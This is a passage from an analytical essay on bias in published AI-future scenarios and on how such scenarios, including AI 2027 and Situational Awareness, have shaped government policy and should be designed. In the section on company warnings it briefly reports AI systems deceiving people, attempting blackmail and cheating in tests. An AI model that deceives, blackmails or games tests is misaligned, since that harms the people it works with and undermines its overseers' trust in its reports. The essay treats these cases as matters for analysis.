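Comparing authors who want different things would give better evidence of bias. The companies' interest would be a plausible explanation if they alone expected rapid progress, but MIRI, which would like them to stop, and the AI Futures Project, which wants governments to slow them down, also expect AI to become extremely powerful. Fear might lead these two groups to overestimate the speed of progress, just as profit might lead a company to. Many of these people also read and advise one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Still, it makes it hard to believe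 that the companies invented the idea of rapid progress to attract investors.

The authors differ much more in which bad outcomes for the companies they consider.

| Future | Altman | GO-Science (2026) | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments halt the most advanced AI | Absent | Absent | Possible under a treaty, one of CFG's nine main factors |
| The public rejects AI | Absent, because people adapt | Protests and hostile parties, but AI keeps advancing | Considered, but not as a main factor |
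| Leading AI companies lose value | Absent | Happens in Open Frontier | Happens in one ending of Plateau |

The last row fits the idea of commercial bias best. A government office and a think tank both imagined falling share prices, but the head of OpenAI didn't mention them. The other rows are less clear. GO-Science also left out a halt, although it has no shares to protect. CFG imagined that more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese might want to shut AI progress down, but treated this mainly as a cause of other events, such as a treaty. Altman was writing a short personal essay and didn't have to cover every possibility. Few chief executives publish accounts of how their company might fail, except in legally required risk warnings.

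A larger comparison suggests that the type of author does matter. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2023 study by Onur Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft of Europe's AI Act, which found that different kinds of organisation described the problems differently. This would be expected if interests shape accounts of AI, but also if each organisation wrote about what it knew best.

Honest authors make mistakes too, but some of their predictions should be too fast and others too slow. If companies' predictions were consistently too fast, and other people's weren't, that would be good evidence of bias.

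So far, though, a reader who cut the companies' predictions in half to allow for their motives would have made worse predictions. In 2025 Altman predicted that AI would probably find new insights in 2026, and it did. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and in November, as Understanding AI reported, a mathematician at his company used its AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd's forecasters, most of whom had no AI to sell, had mainly expected slower progress.

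A few correct predictions from two men don't prove that companies are unbiased. Both men also word their predictions in ways that are hard to check. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". AI has since met one part of his definition by proving unsolved theorems, but because he wrote "could", he wouldn't have been wrong if it hadn't. These predictions are also about speed, while the companies have most to gain from people believing that AI will make nearly everyone better off and that people will adapt. It is too early to check those claims. Altman's prediction about new insights shows that he understood his industry, but it is little evidence that the loss of whole classes of jobs will be as manageable as he expects.

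### When a company's warning serves the company

Courts often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person making it, because people rarely invent such things. Amodei makes several statements of this kind. He writes that AI systems have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated in tests, and that Anthropic's own models have misbehaved in similar ways. Suppose a company would report misbehaviour 60% of the time if it had happened and 2% of the time if it hadn't. A reader who thought misbehaviour 50% likely before seeing the report should then think it 97% likely. These figures are invented, like those for the assurance of safety, but they show why an admission can be much more informative than an assurance.

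Amodei's essay shows that companies sometimes publish grim futures as well as cheerful ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted massive job losses among the essay's warnings, and a company would be unlikely to put those in an advertisement.

Critics reply that when a company warns that AI could overthrow governments, it also tells investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning can make the company look more responsible than its rivals, and it can lead to rules that a rich company will find easier to follow than a small one. Quartz described Amodei as speaking "from a podium built out of venture capital", and took his argument to be that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. That argument could hurt Anthropic by implying that outsiders must restrain it, but it could also help the company by excusing it for staying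 in the race.

The reply has some force, but if critics treat both cheerful and grim essays as evidence that a company is selling AI, no essay could count against their theory. Critics should say beforehand what a self-interested company would never publish, such as an argument for closing the company down, a forecast that AI will disappoint, or a demand for rules that would cost the company more than its rivals. Amodei concedes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, but he treats this as a reason for caution in making rules, and he assumes rapid progress in the essay.

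When a company admits a specific fault, that is better evidence of honesty than a general warning. Saying "AI might be dangerous" does a company little harm and may even attract attention, while saying "Our model misbehaved in this test" gives customers a reason to hesitate and rivals something to quote. However, a company that has built its reputation on safety research may lose less by such an admission than another company would.

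Amodei was already complaining in 2024 that people took him for a pessimist because he talked about risks so much. This makes it less likely that he adopted his warnings to suit the politics of 2026, when, by his own account, opportunity had become more fashionable than risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies are also the better place to look for self-interest, because they determine what Anthropic would have to give up. Amodei asks for rules that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but he wants them to impose as little burden as possible for now.

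A company would give up more by promising to stop. Some AI companies have published safety policies under which they should, in theory, pause if they reach certain danger thresholds without the right safeguards. CFG considered a future in which a leading company crosses one of these thresholds unprepared, and was very unsure whether the company would pause or find a way to carry on.

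## How scenarios have influenced policy

A slanted scenario does the most damage when a government acts on it, but it is hard to tell whether a government has done so. Authors like to report that officials use their work, and officials tend to cite research that supports decisions they have already made. A policy can also resemble a scenario only because both respond to the same news.

### Three grades of influence

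People often confuse three claims: that someone in authority read a document, that officials used it in their work, and that it changed what they decided. Each claim requires much stronger evidence than the one before it.

| Grade | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Read or cited | A citation in an official paper, or the reader's own statement | Press coverage or download figures |
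| Used in an official process | A record of how officials worked with it, ideally written by them | The publisher's statement that it is popular |
| Changed a decision | Plans from before and after, or a decision-maker who explains what would have happened otherwise | A later policy that looks similar |

President Ronald Reagan's response to the film *WarGames* shows what good evidence of a changed decision looks like. In June 1983 he watched the film, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

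We know who watched the film, what he asked because of it, and what order followed, but the film wasn't the only cause. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about the same weakness since 1967, so the film may mainly have brought an old warning to the attention of someone who could act on it. In every case below, the evidence that an AI scenario influenced policy is weaker.

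### How the health department used the 2026 set

The best-documented use is by England's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). Two of its officials supplied a case study, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published with its 2026 scenarios. DHSC wanted to find out where its current strategies might fail and identify actions that would make sense in several futures.

GO-Science had treated AI's capability as a critical uncertainty, but DHSC made it an assumption by keeping only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and care is how the British system deploys, governs and captures value from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI will exist.

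That is a sensible question for a health ministry, which can do little about the speed of AI research, but it doesn't quite justify dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Even in those two scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and contributes to drug discovery, so advanced AI exists in all five futures. DHSC made a stronger assumption, that by about 2030 AI will match most people at most mental tasks.

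Dropping two scenarios to settle one uncertainty also narrowed some of the others, as the ranges of GO-Science's scores show.

| Uncertainty | Range in all five scenarios | Range in the three DHSC kept |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 3–5 |
| Access | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Security | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Adoption | 1–5 | 4–5 |
| Labour displacement | 1–5 | 2–5 |
| Global cooperation | 1–5 | 1–5 |

DHSC meant to narrow the range of AI capability, but it narrowed the range of adoption even more, because very capable AI is always widely used in GO-Science's scenarios. Yet DHSC had listed how deeply AI would be integrated into health and care as one of its uncertainties. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and worries about reliability and legal liability slow adoption more generally. A health ministry has more reason than most to plan for these obstacles.

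DHSC may have restored some of this variety. It reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties for health and care, extended each scenario further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the results were credible and complete. Its assumption of high capability has also held up well so far, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026. I suspect most departments would make the same assumption if they had to choose one. But because DHSC's scenarios all assume high capability, its officials can't use them to question that assumption.

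The case study is good evidence that officials used the scenarios, but not that they decided anything differently, since it includes no example of a strategy, budget or contract that DHSC changed. It was published at the same time as the scenarios, so DHSC must have worked from a draft, and any decision may still be to come.

GO-Science also reports that departments have widely used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the set is in regular demand. If so, the first set gets the same grade, but the evidence is weaker because GO-Science published the scenarios itself and doesn't name the policies.

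Readers can also change a set of scenarios as they pass it on. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a July magazine article for civil servants, covered the new set and reported that "the government expects" the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. GO-Science had marked its report as "not a statement of policy" and asked readers not to treat this finding as a prediction. The article also told departments to backcast from one desirable scenario, whereas GO-Science had also suggested picking desired outcomes from across all the scenarios. These small changes both push readers towards a single future.

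### Scenarios written for a summit

GO-Science's first set of scenarios reached ministers more directly. GO-Science did the research between April and September 2023, and the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) included short versions of the five scenarios. It was an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government published both on 26 October, the week before the summit. In a speech that morning, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), the prime minister said that the reports gave "a stark warning".

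GO-Science prepared the scenarios to inform the summit, which counts as use in an official process. The scenarios may also have influenced two decisions. Countries at the summit agreed to support an international report on the science of AI risk, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

The timing makes it unlikely that the scenarios caused either decision. Sunak had announced the summit in June, and he announced the institute in the same speech as the reports. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had created that spring. Officials could have seen GO-Science's early research before June, but they had plenty of other reasons to worry. GO-Science mentions that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users within two months, and that in March prominent researchers had called for a six-month pause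 in training the most powerful systems.

The scenarios' influence is also hard to separate from that of the other material released with them. In his speech, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the published analysis also drew on intelligence assessments. Those assessments could have alarmed Sunak even if he hadn't read the five scenarios about 2030. Delegates could have read only the short versions of the scenarios, because GO-Science didn't publish the full set until April 2025.

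Policy probably also influenced the scenarios. The government had already decided to bring countries together when it sought a paper to inform their discussions, and GO-Science recommended stronger cooperation after every scenario. I see no sign that GO-Science tailored its advice to fit that decision, and the advice may well be right. But because the decision came first, a minister could not accurately cite the scenarios as an independent reason for holding the summit.

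The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, reported a different complaint about the government's view of the future, that the summit had a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". GO-Science's scenarios fit that description because GO-Science deliberately left out favourable futures. But the scenarios didn't create the impression, since critics had complained before the government published them.

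The report that countries agreed to support at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Its 2026 edition drew on the OECD's four scenarios to describe how far AI might progress by 2030. Governments had asked for the assessment, so this also counts as use in an official process, but only marginally, because the report sets out evidence without recommending policies and didn't test any policy against the scenarios. To show that the OECD's scenarios had changed a decision, someone would have to find a government that changed a plan because of the assessment.

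### What a vice president took from *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the American vice president, J.D. Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Daniel Kokotajlo's paper *AI 2027* and worried about the issues it raised. But when Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

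In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using a suspect AI for much the same reason, and almost everyone dies. Vance already held the view that the story was meant to discourage. That February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Reading the story doesn't seem to have changed his view much.

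Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that two people can accept the same forecast and still act differently because they have different aims, options and attitudes to risk. They also think that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows what difference a decision would make. For example, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a treaty would reduce it to 10% or leave it unchanged.

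Vance's remarks are good evidence that he read *AI 2027*, and no evidence that officials used it or decided anything because of it.

### *Situational Awareness* and the call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that tells one story about the future. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best AI and the efficiency of the algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Together that makes a tenfold improvement each year and 10,000-fold over four years. He added further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work for longer.

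Aschenbrenner argued from the leap between earlier models that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He thought automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and that superintelligence would follow before the end of the decade. He expected the American government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, in a project he compared with the building of the atomic bomb, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. His essays are both a forecast and a recommendation. They fit the charge of favouring one official future better than *AI 2027* does, although Aschenbrenner argues for his future at length and doesn't pretend that it is safe.

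Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI first among its annual recommendations.

The similarity is striking, and the commissioners could easily have known the essays, which people in Washington were discussing that summer. But the usual case for a link rests only on timing and similarity, and the similarity would be stronger evidence if people hadn't been calling for new Manhattan Projects ever since the first one. Better evidence would be something peculiar to Aschenbrenner in the commission's reasoning, such as one of his figures or mistakes, or, better still, testimony from a commissioner.

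*Situational Awareness* may have influenced the commission, but on this evidence even the claim that the commission read or cited it is a guess. Proof of a link would show that people used the essays in an official process, but not that the essays influenced a decision by Congress, because the commission only gives advice.

The comparison has since spread to things Aschenbrenner didn't propose. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science by using AI and government laboratories, and likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The programme doesn't aim to acquire AGI, so anyone who judged the essays' influence only by mentions of the Manhattan Project would wrongly count it as a success for them.

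### Where the race framing came from

American officials often describe AI policy as a race with China, and both Aschenbrenner's scenario and *AI 2027* put such a race near their centre. The order of events shows how much of this framing the two scenarios could have caused.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's government sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 |
| March 2021 | A commission created by Congress urges the United States to win the technological competition with China |
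| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| November 2024 | The US-China Commission calls for a race to AGI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases a model trained for a fraction of what Western rivals spent |
| April 2025 | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race* |
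| September 2026 | AI companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

The race framing and the most consequential policy based on it, the chip controls, are both older than either story. But the stories could have changed what people thought the race was for. In 2021 the prize was a general lead in technology, and by late 2024 the commission wanted AGI in particular. *Situational Awareness* is one plausible cause of that change. However, OpenAI had made AGI its stated aim years earlier, and its products had by then convinced many people that the aim was realistic.

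By July 2025, American officials also had more direct reasons for urgency, which they would have noticed without reading any scenarios. GO-Science thinks that DeepSeek's release and China's later lead in freely downloadable models ended America's uncontested leadership in AI.

Companies were lobbying as well. The administration received more than 10,000 public comments on its Action Plan. In its comment, OpenAI argued that America had to stay ahead of China, and asked for relief from state laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. The British paper on future risks had warned in 2023 that commercial incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Lobbying isn't always a separate cause from scenarios, though, because a company that wants fewer rules can give officials a vivid story about losing to China. When that happens, I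 don't know how anyone would separate the effect of the story from the effect of the lobbying.

The title of the September 2026 accord is weak evidence that the scenarios influenced policy, although it contains a term their writers favour, "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?* that the administration now uses the term for AI of every kind. If officials had borrowed the idea from *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, they would probably have kept the distinction between today's AI and something far beyond it, on which both stories depend.

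The accord does not commit companies to going faster, either. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Three months before signing it, the same administration had made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. A government can believe it is in a race and still slow its own companies down, so the race framing predicts less about policy than its critics sometimes assume.

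At least one senior official, Vance, read one of the scenarios that frame AI as a race, but the evidence doesn't show that these scenarios changed the Action Plan or the accord.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A scenario's influence affects its forecast as well as policy. If a published scenario changes what people do, it can change the future it describes, which is called reflexivity.

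Sarma and colleagues describe how this could work for AGI. (Large language models drafted most of their report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) Optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed AI up, while pessimistic ones may slow it down by reducing investment or making people complacent. Forecasts can also provoke regulation that nobody intended.

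Moore's law is an example of a forecast that became a timetable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology plans, so firms that made chips, machines and materials could all prepare for the same date. Each also knew that its rivals were working to that schedule, so it had to keep up. Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

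Sarma and colleagues don't think this is necessarily bad, and they are right that a shared target can be useful. A supplier is unlikely to build a costly machine for a chip that nobody else plans to make. But belief alone wasn't enough. Chip makers kept to the timetable for decades because it was physically possible, whereas passenger aircraft stopped getting faster even though people looked forward to supersonic travel.

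AI has no official timetable, but investors can have a similar effect. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. A forecaster who invests in the companies that would build the future he predicts makes that future slightly more likely. The effect is probably small compared with that of spending by the largest technology companies. They more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and rising revenue and better models gave them reasons to do so.

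Reflexivity would matter more in a race between governments. If American officials announce that China is racing towards superintelligence, Chinese officials may decide to start racing, even if they had other plans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objected to an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because China would see it and respond, perhaps by sabotage. Nobody has shown that a published scenario pushed China into anything. But I expect a mistaken story to do the most harm between governments, because they can't easily check each other's intentions.

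A forecast that helps to fulfil itself is hard to score fairly. Someone who predicted in 1990 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling was right, but may have understood only that the whole industry was planning for it. In an extreme case, where each company invests only if it expects the others to, a forecast of either a boom or stagnation could come true if enough companies believed it, and a forecaster's success would mostly reflect the size of their audience.

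### Warnings that help to make themselves false

If GO-Science's scenarios help officials prevent the worst outcomes, the Take-Off scenario will look like a poor guess about 2030.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. Suppose also that governments are more likely to act when the published risk is higher, and that a published risk of 40% gives a 40% chance of action.

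| Published risk | Chance that governments act | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 28% |
| 28% | 28% | about 32% |
| 31% | 31% | about 31% |

If a forecaster publishes a 40% risk of disaster, which would be accurate if governments did nothing, governments respond and the risk falls below her forecast. If she lowers the forecast to 28%, they relax and the risk rises again. Only a forecast of about 31% stays accurate once published. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a figure exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how governments will react, which may be harder to predict than the disaster.

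Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, because it hasn't arrived. They cite a review of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts. Even when AGI does arrive, reflexivity will make the forecasts hard to score. AGI may come early partly because confident forecasts brought in money, or late because alarming ones led governments to slow it down.

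With some warnings, we can compare people who acted on them with people who didn't. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. That could mean the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests some exaggeration, although those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

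A comparison like that might work for some harms in AI scenarios, such as unemployment, because countries will adopt different policies, but it won't work for a disaster that affects the whole world at once.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by stating their conditions. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that say how the expected dates would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. A forecaster could then give one probability of disaster by 2035 if the United States and China sign a treaty by 2028, and another if they don't. Persuading them to sign would no longer make the second estimate wrong. But only one of the two conditions can occur. If the countries sign, we won't find out how accurate the no-treaty forecast was, though it is the one that would have persuaded them.

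## Ways to design scenario sets that do not favour one future

Planners have suggested many ways to stop a scenario set from favouring one future, such as writing down the official future first or asking rival teams to write separate sets. Researchers have tested hardly any of these practices in controlled experiments. They have more often studied whether scenario exercises change people's judgement at all, and the size of that effect limits how much a better design could achieve.

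### Whether scenarios change people's minds

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which business students estimated things such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, as planners would hope. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question longer.

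*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) reports an experiment in which 186 psychology students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast quantities such as the world's population over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make students less confident than reading one.

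Both results could be right, because a person can feel surer of a forecast while putting a wider range around it. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. Still, the rise in confidence is a problem for anyone who publishes several scenarios to make readers humble. Readers may feel they understand the future better because they have read several versions of it.

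The most useful evidence about experienced decision-makers comes from American transport planning. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency. Experts from freight companies, government and elsewhere judged which investments, such as roads or rail lines, the host agency should make for the next 30 years. Each expert worked through one scenario in a group, then heard from the groups that had worked on the others.

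At the port, the experts changed 69.5% of their judgements between the start and the end, but their average confidence only rose from 81.1% to 81.4%. The direction of the changes depended on which scenario an expert had worked on. If an expert's group thought an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements moved in favour of it, compared with 47% for all investments. If the group thought it wasteful, 69% moved against it, compared with 53% for all investments.

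This partly supports the worry about favoured scenarios. Someone who reads a set but thinks hard about only one scenario will probably come to prefer the policies that suit it. However, Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. People rarely answer a long questionnaire the same way twice, so some answers may have changed without the scenario. Each group had also just voted on which investments were useful, so some experts may have been following their colleagues more than the scenario.

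Experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand changed it only 37% of the time after one scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements. Part of the gap is because their certainty could only fall, not rise. But people are often certain of their official future, so scenarios may have the least effect on the belief an organisation most needs to question.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. The least flexible option got 65% of their recommendations before the workshop and 50% after it. This is encouraging, because an organisation can keep its options open even if its managers never agree on which future is most likely.

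Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, used a stronger design. They randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains instead of losses. It also raised students' ratings of the quality of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but people may rate a decision higher when it took more work.

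Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, point out that students differ from executives and that the task lacked much of what makes real planning hard. They also could not reproduce Schoemaker's 1993 findings in a similar experiment. Planners use at least 23 approaches to writing scenarios, and few have been tested, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

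Few experiments compare scenarios with what an organisation would otherwise use, often a forecast. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) describes one that used a computer tool for managing a fishery. The tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. People shown scenarios more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

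None of these experiments tested what happens when an official reads a published set alone, which is how most people encounter AI scenarios. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a game of several rounds in which players had to change their strategy to succeed. A publisher could test this with a similar game, giving players different versions of an AI scenario set and seeing who keeps preparing for the expected future after it fails to arrive.

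### Writing down the official future first

Shared assumptions are hard to remove because the people who hold them often haven't noticed them. A planner can start by asking managers, separately and in private, what they expect by 2030, and then compare the answers with budgets, contracts and hiring plans. If a ministry's managers say that AI could develop in many ways but have just signed a ten-year contract for today's software, the contract is better evidence of what they assume. The planner then lists the assumptions as plain statements on one page, and checks that at least one scenario contradicts each statement that matters to a decision.

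The evidence for this practice comes from case histories, such as that of Shell's 1972 scenarios. In *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008) compare a successful exercise with a failed one and argue that interviews beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation will be. A comparison of two organisations is weak evidence, but a few interviews are inexpensive enough to be worth doing anyway.

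The main risk of a page that describes the expected future is that it anchors the scenarios. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies in which Megan Crawford gave managers, executives and students real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views changed how they saw the future and which scenarios they developed, and the page could have the same effect. It is probably safer for one group to write the page and for another to draft the scenarios before seeing it.

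### Publishing the discarded combinations

Readers can more easily find the futures a scenario set omits if its authors publish the rules they used to remove combinations. For each rule, the authors should say whether they thought the combinations it removed were impossible, unlikely or just unimportant. GO-Science hasn't listed the candidates its experts voted on in 2023, but CFG has published several of its rules, with reasons.

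One rule removes the 128 of CFG's 512 combinations in which the American and Chinese governments race for a decisive lead in AI before AI has greatly sped up AI research. CFG reasons that governments would probably not make AI such a high security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. A reader could object that the United States was already restricting chip sales to China in 2022.

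Another rule removes futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others, the United States has only a narrow lead over China, and there is no international agreement on AI safety. The first two conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American, because the United States would then have more than a narrow lead. But the rule also removes futures in which a Chinese company is far ahead and there is no agreement. This is because CFG's factor has only two values, an American lead of at least a year and a "narrow" American lead, so a Chinese lead has to count as the second.

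CFG also describes a narrow lead as at least a year in its explanation of this rule, but as less than a year in its list of factors. Outsiders could find both problems only because CFG had published its reasoning. That is a good argument for publishing the reasoning behind scenarios, although no study seems to have tested whether ordinary readers use such lists.

The practice takes little work, since the scenario writers have already made the decisions, but forcing publishers to do it might achieve less than hoped. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Belinda Wade and others of the climate scenarios that reporting rules require from 24 large Australian companies. Many companies treated the work as a formality, and most gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios. Their methods also varied so much that a company could choose the futures that made it look good.

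### Keeping what is likely apart from what people want

People often favour a scenario because they mix up how likely it is with how welcome it would be. Authors can separate the two judgements by asking forecasters to estimate roughly how likely each scenario is, and asking people the policy would affect how much they would like to live in it. They can then print the answers in separate columns and look for gaps. If every likely scenario is also pleasant, the set probably needs another scenario.

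It also helps to give every scenario some winners and losers, and to avoid building two scenarios as exact opposites. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product sales and a stock market index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts. This is a mistake, because describing a good year doesn't change what would happen in a bad one. People who read both a hopeful and a terrible AI scenario could make the same mistake and see each as more extreme than if they had read it alone.

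Nobody seems to have tested whether separate columns prevent this. Their main drawback is that authors have to say something about how likely each future is, and many don't want to. CFG considered doing so but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future on its merits. A rough ranking by likelihood might be a reasonable compromise, since readers don't need exact probabilities to notice that the future they want isn't the one the authors expect.

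### Adding breaks on purpose

To avoid a set that contains only smooth change, scenario writers can list the kinds of abrupt change that no scenario includes and add at least one, dated soon after publication. They then need to explain how it would begin. "Investors panic" is too vague. They could state which company missed which payment, who had lent it the money, and why the lenders didn't wait.

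A weak explanation of how an extreme outcome could happen can make that outcome seem less likely. Schoemaker's *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when people had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes, the ranges around their forecasts sometimes shrank because they didn't believe their own reasons. If AI researchers invent an unconvincing banking crisis, they could leave readers less worried about a crash. It would be safer to ask a banker to write it, or to borrow the details from a real crisis.

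Authors also have a reason to avoid breaks, because a narrow range makes them look more expert. *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects* (Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) found that decision-makers had more confidence in a project team's expertise when its best and worst cases for future cash flow were close together. A publisher whose scenarios include a crash, a war and a sudden leap in AI might therefore seem less competent than one whose futures all look alike, even if the wider range is more accurate.

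The benefit is harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues say planners have found that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. That sounds plausible for something like a second AI supplier, which a ministry could use in a war or an ordinary price dispute, but less plausible for preparations that only one disaster would justify.

### Using rival authors

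Authors who share advisers and data tend to make the same mistakes. A sponsor could reduce this problem by giving two teams the same question and end date and keeping them apart until both have a draft. Each team would then list what the other had assumed without argument, and the sponsor would publish both scenario sets with both lists. Sarma and colleagues also want outsiders to check influential models, and they think decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Requiring the two teams to explain their differences could provide this information.

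Choosing authors who differ from each other matters more than having many authors. If the correlation between five groups' errors fell from 0.5 to 0.2, their estimates would together be as informative as about 2.8 independent estimates instead of 1.7.

CFG took a step in this direction by keeping people with direct industry ties out of its group of 20 outside experts. But the group included Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project, and CFG also thanks Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD's scenarios. The group was independent of AI companies but not of other AI scenario writers. The experts' criticism did widen the set of scenarios. CFG had first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and after hearing from them it added an ending in which the rivalry drags on without a war.

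Crawford's studies suggest that giving teams different background reading is an easy way to make them differ. The studies also suggest that a sponsor could cheat by choosing the reading that leads to the scenarios it wants, so the sponsor should publish what each team read.

Managers may also ignore what outsiders write. Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center did so at first, but Chermack and colleagues report that the exercise eventually led to new alliances and a chief technologist post. A second team needs a lot of money and time. CFG took eight months to produce one set. Two sets would also give busy readers twice as many futures, and they might still pick just one.

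### Involving the public

Officials and AI experts may leave out futures in which ordinary people refuse to use AI, and they may disagree with the public about which futures are good. GO-Science asked 32 members of the public to discuss its 2023 scenarios, but people who discuss finished scenarios can do little to change the axes. It would be better to choose members of the public by lottery, bring them in before choosing the axes, and ask what they would welcome, tolerate or refuse. The scenario writers would then have to explain which suggestions they didn't use and why.

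Chermack and colleagues cite research in which group scenario planning helped participants see how the parts of a problem affect each other and increased their trust in one another. These benefits to participants don't show that the finished scenarios are better or that other readers would trust them more.

A small group can also miss a view that many people hold. If 5% of the population would refuse to let an AI system treat them in hospital, a random group of 32 still has about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of including none of them. A larger group costs more, and somebody still has to choose its background reading. Members can also judge what they would accept better than they can predict when AI will be able to do it, so their preferences belong in the column for what people want.

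### Naming early signs and keeping score

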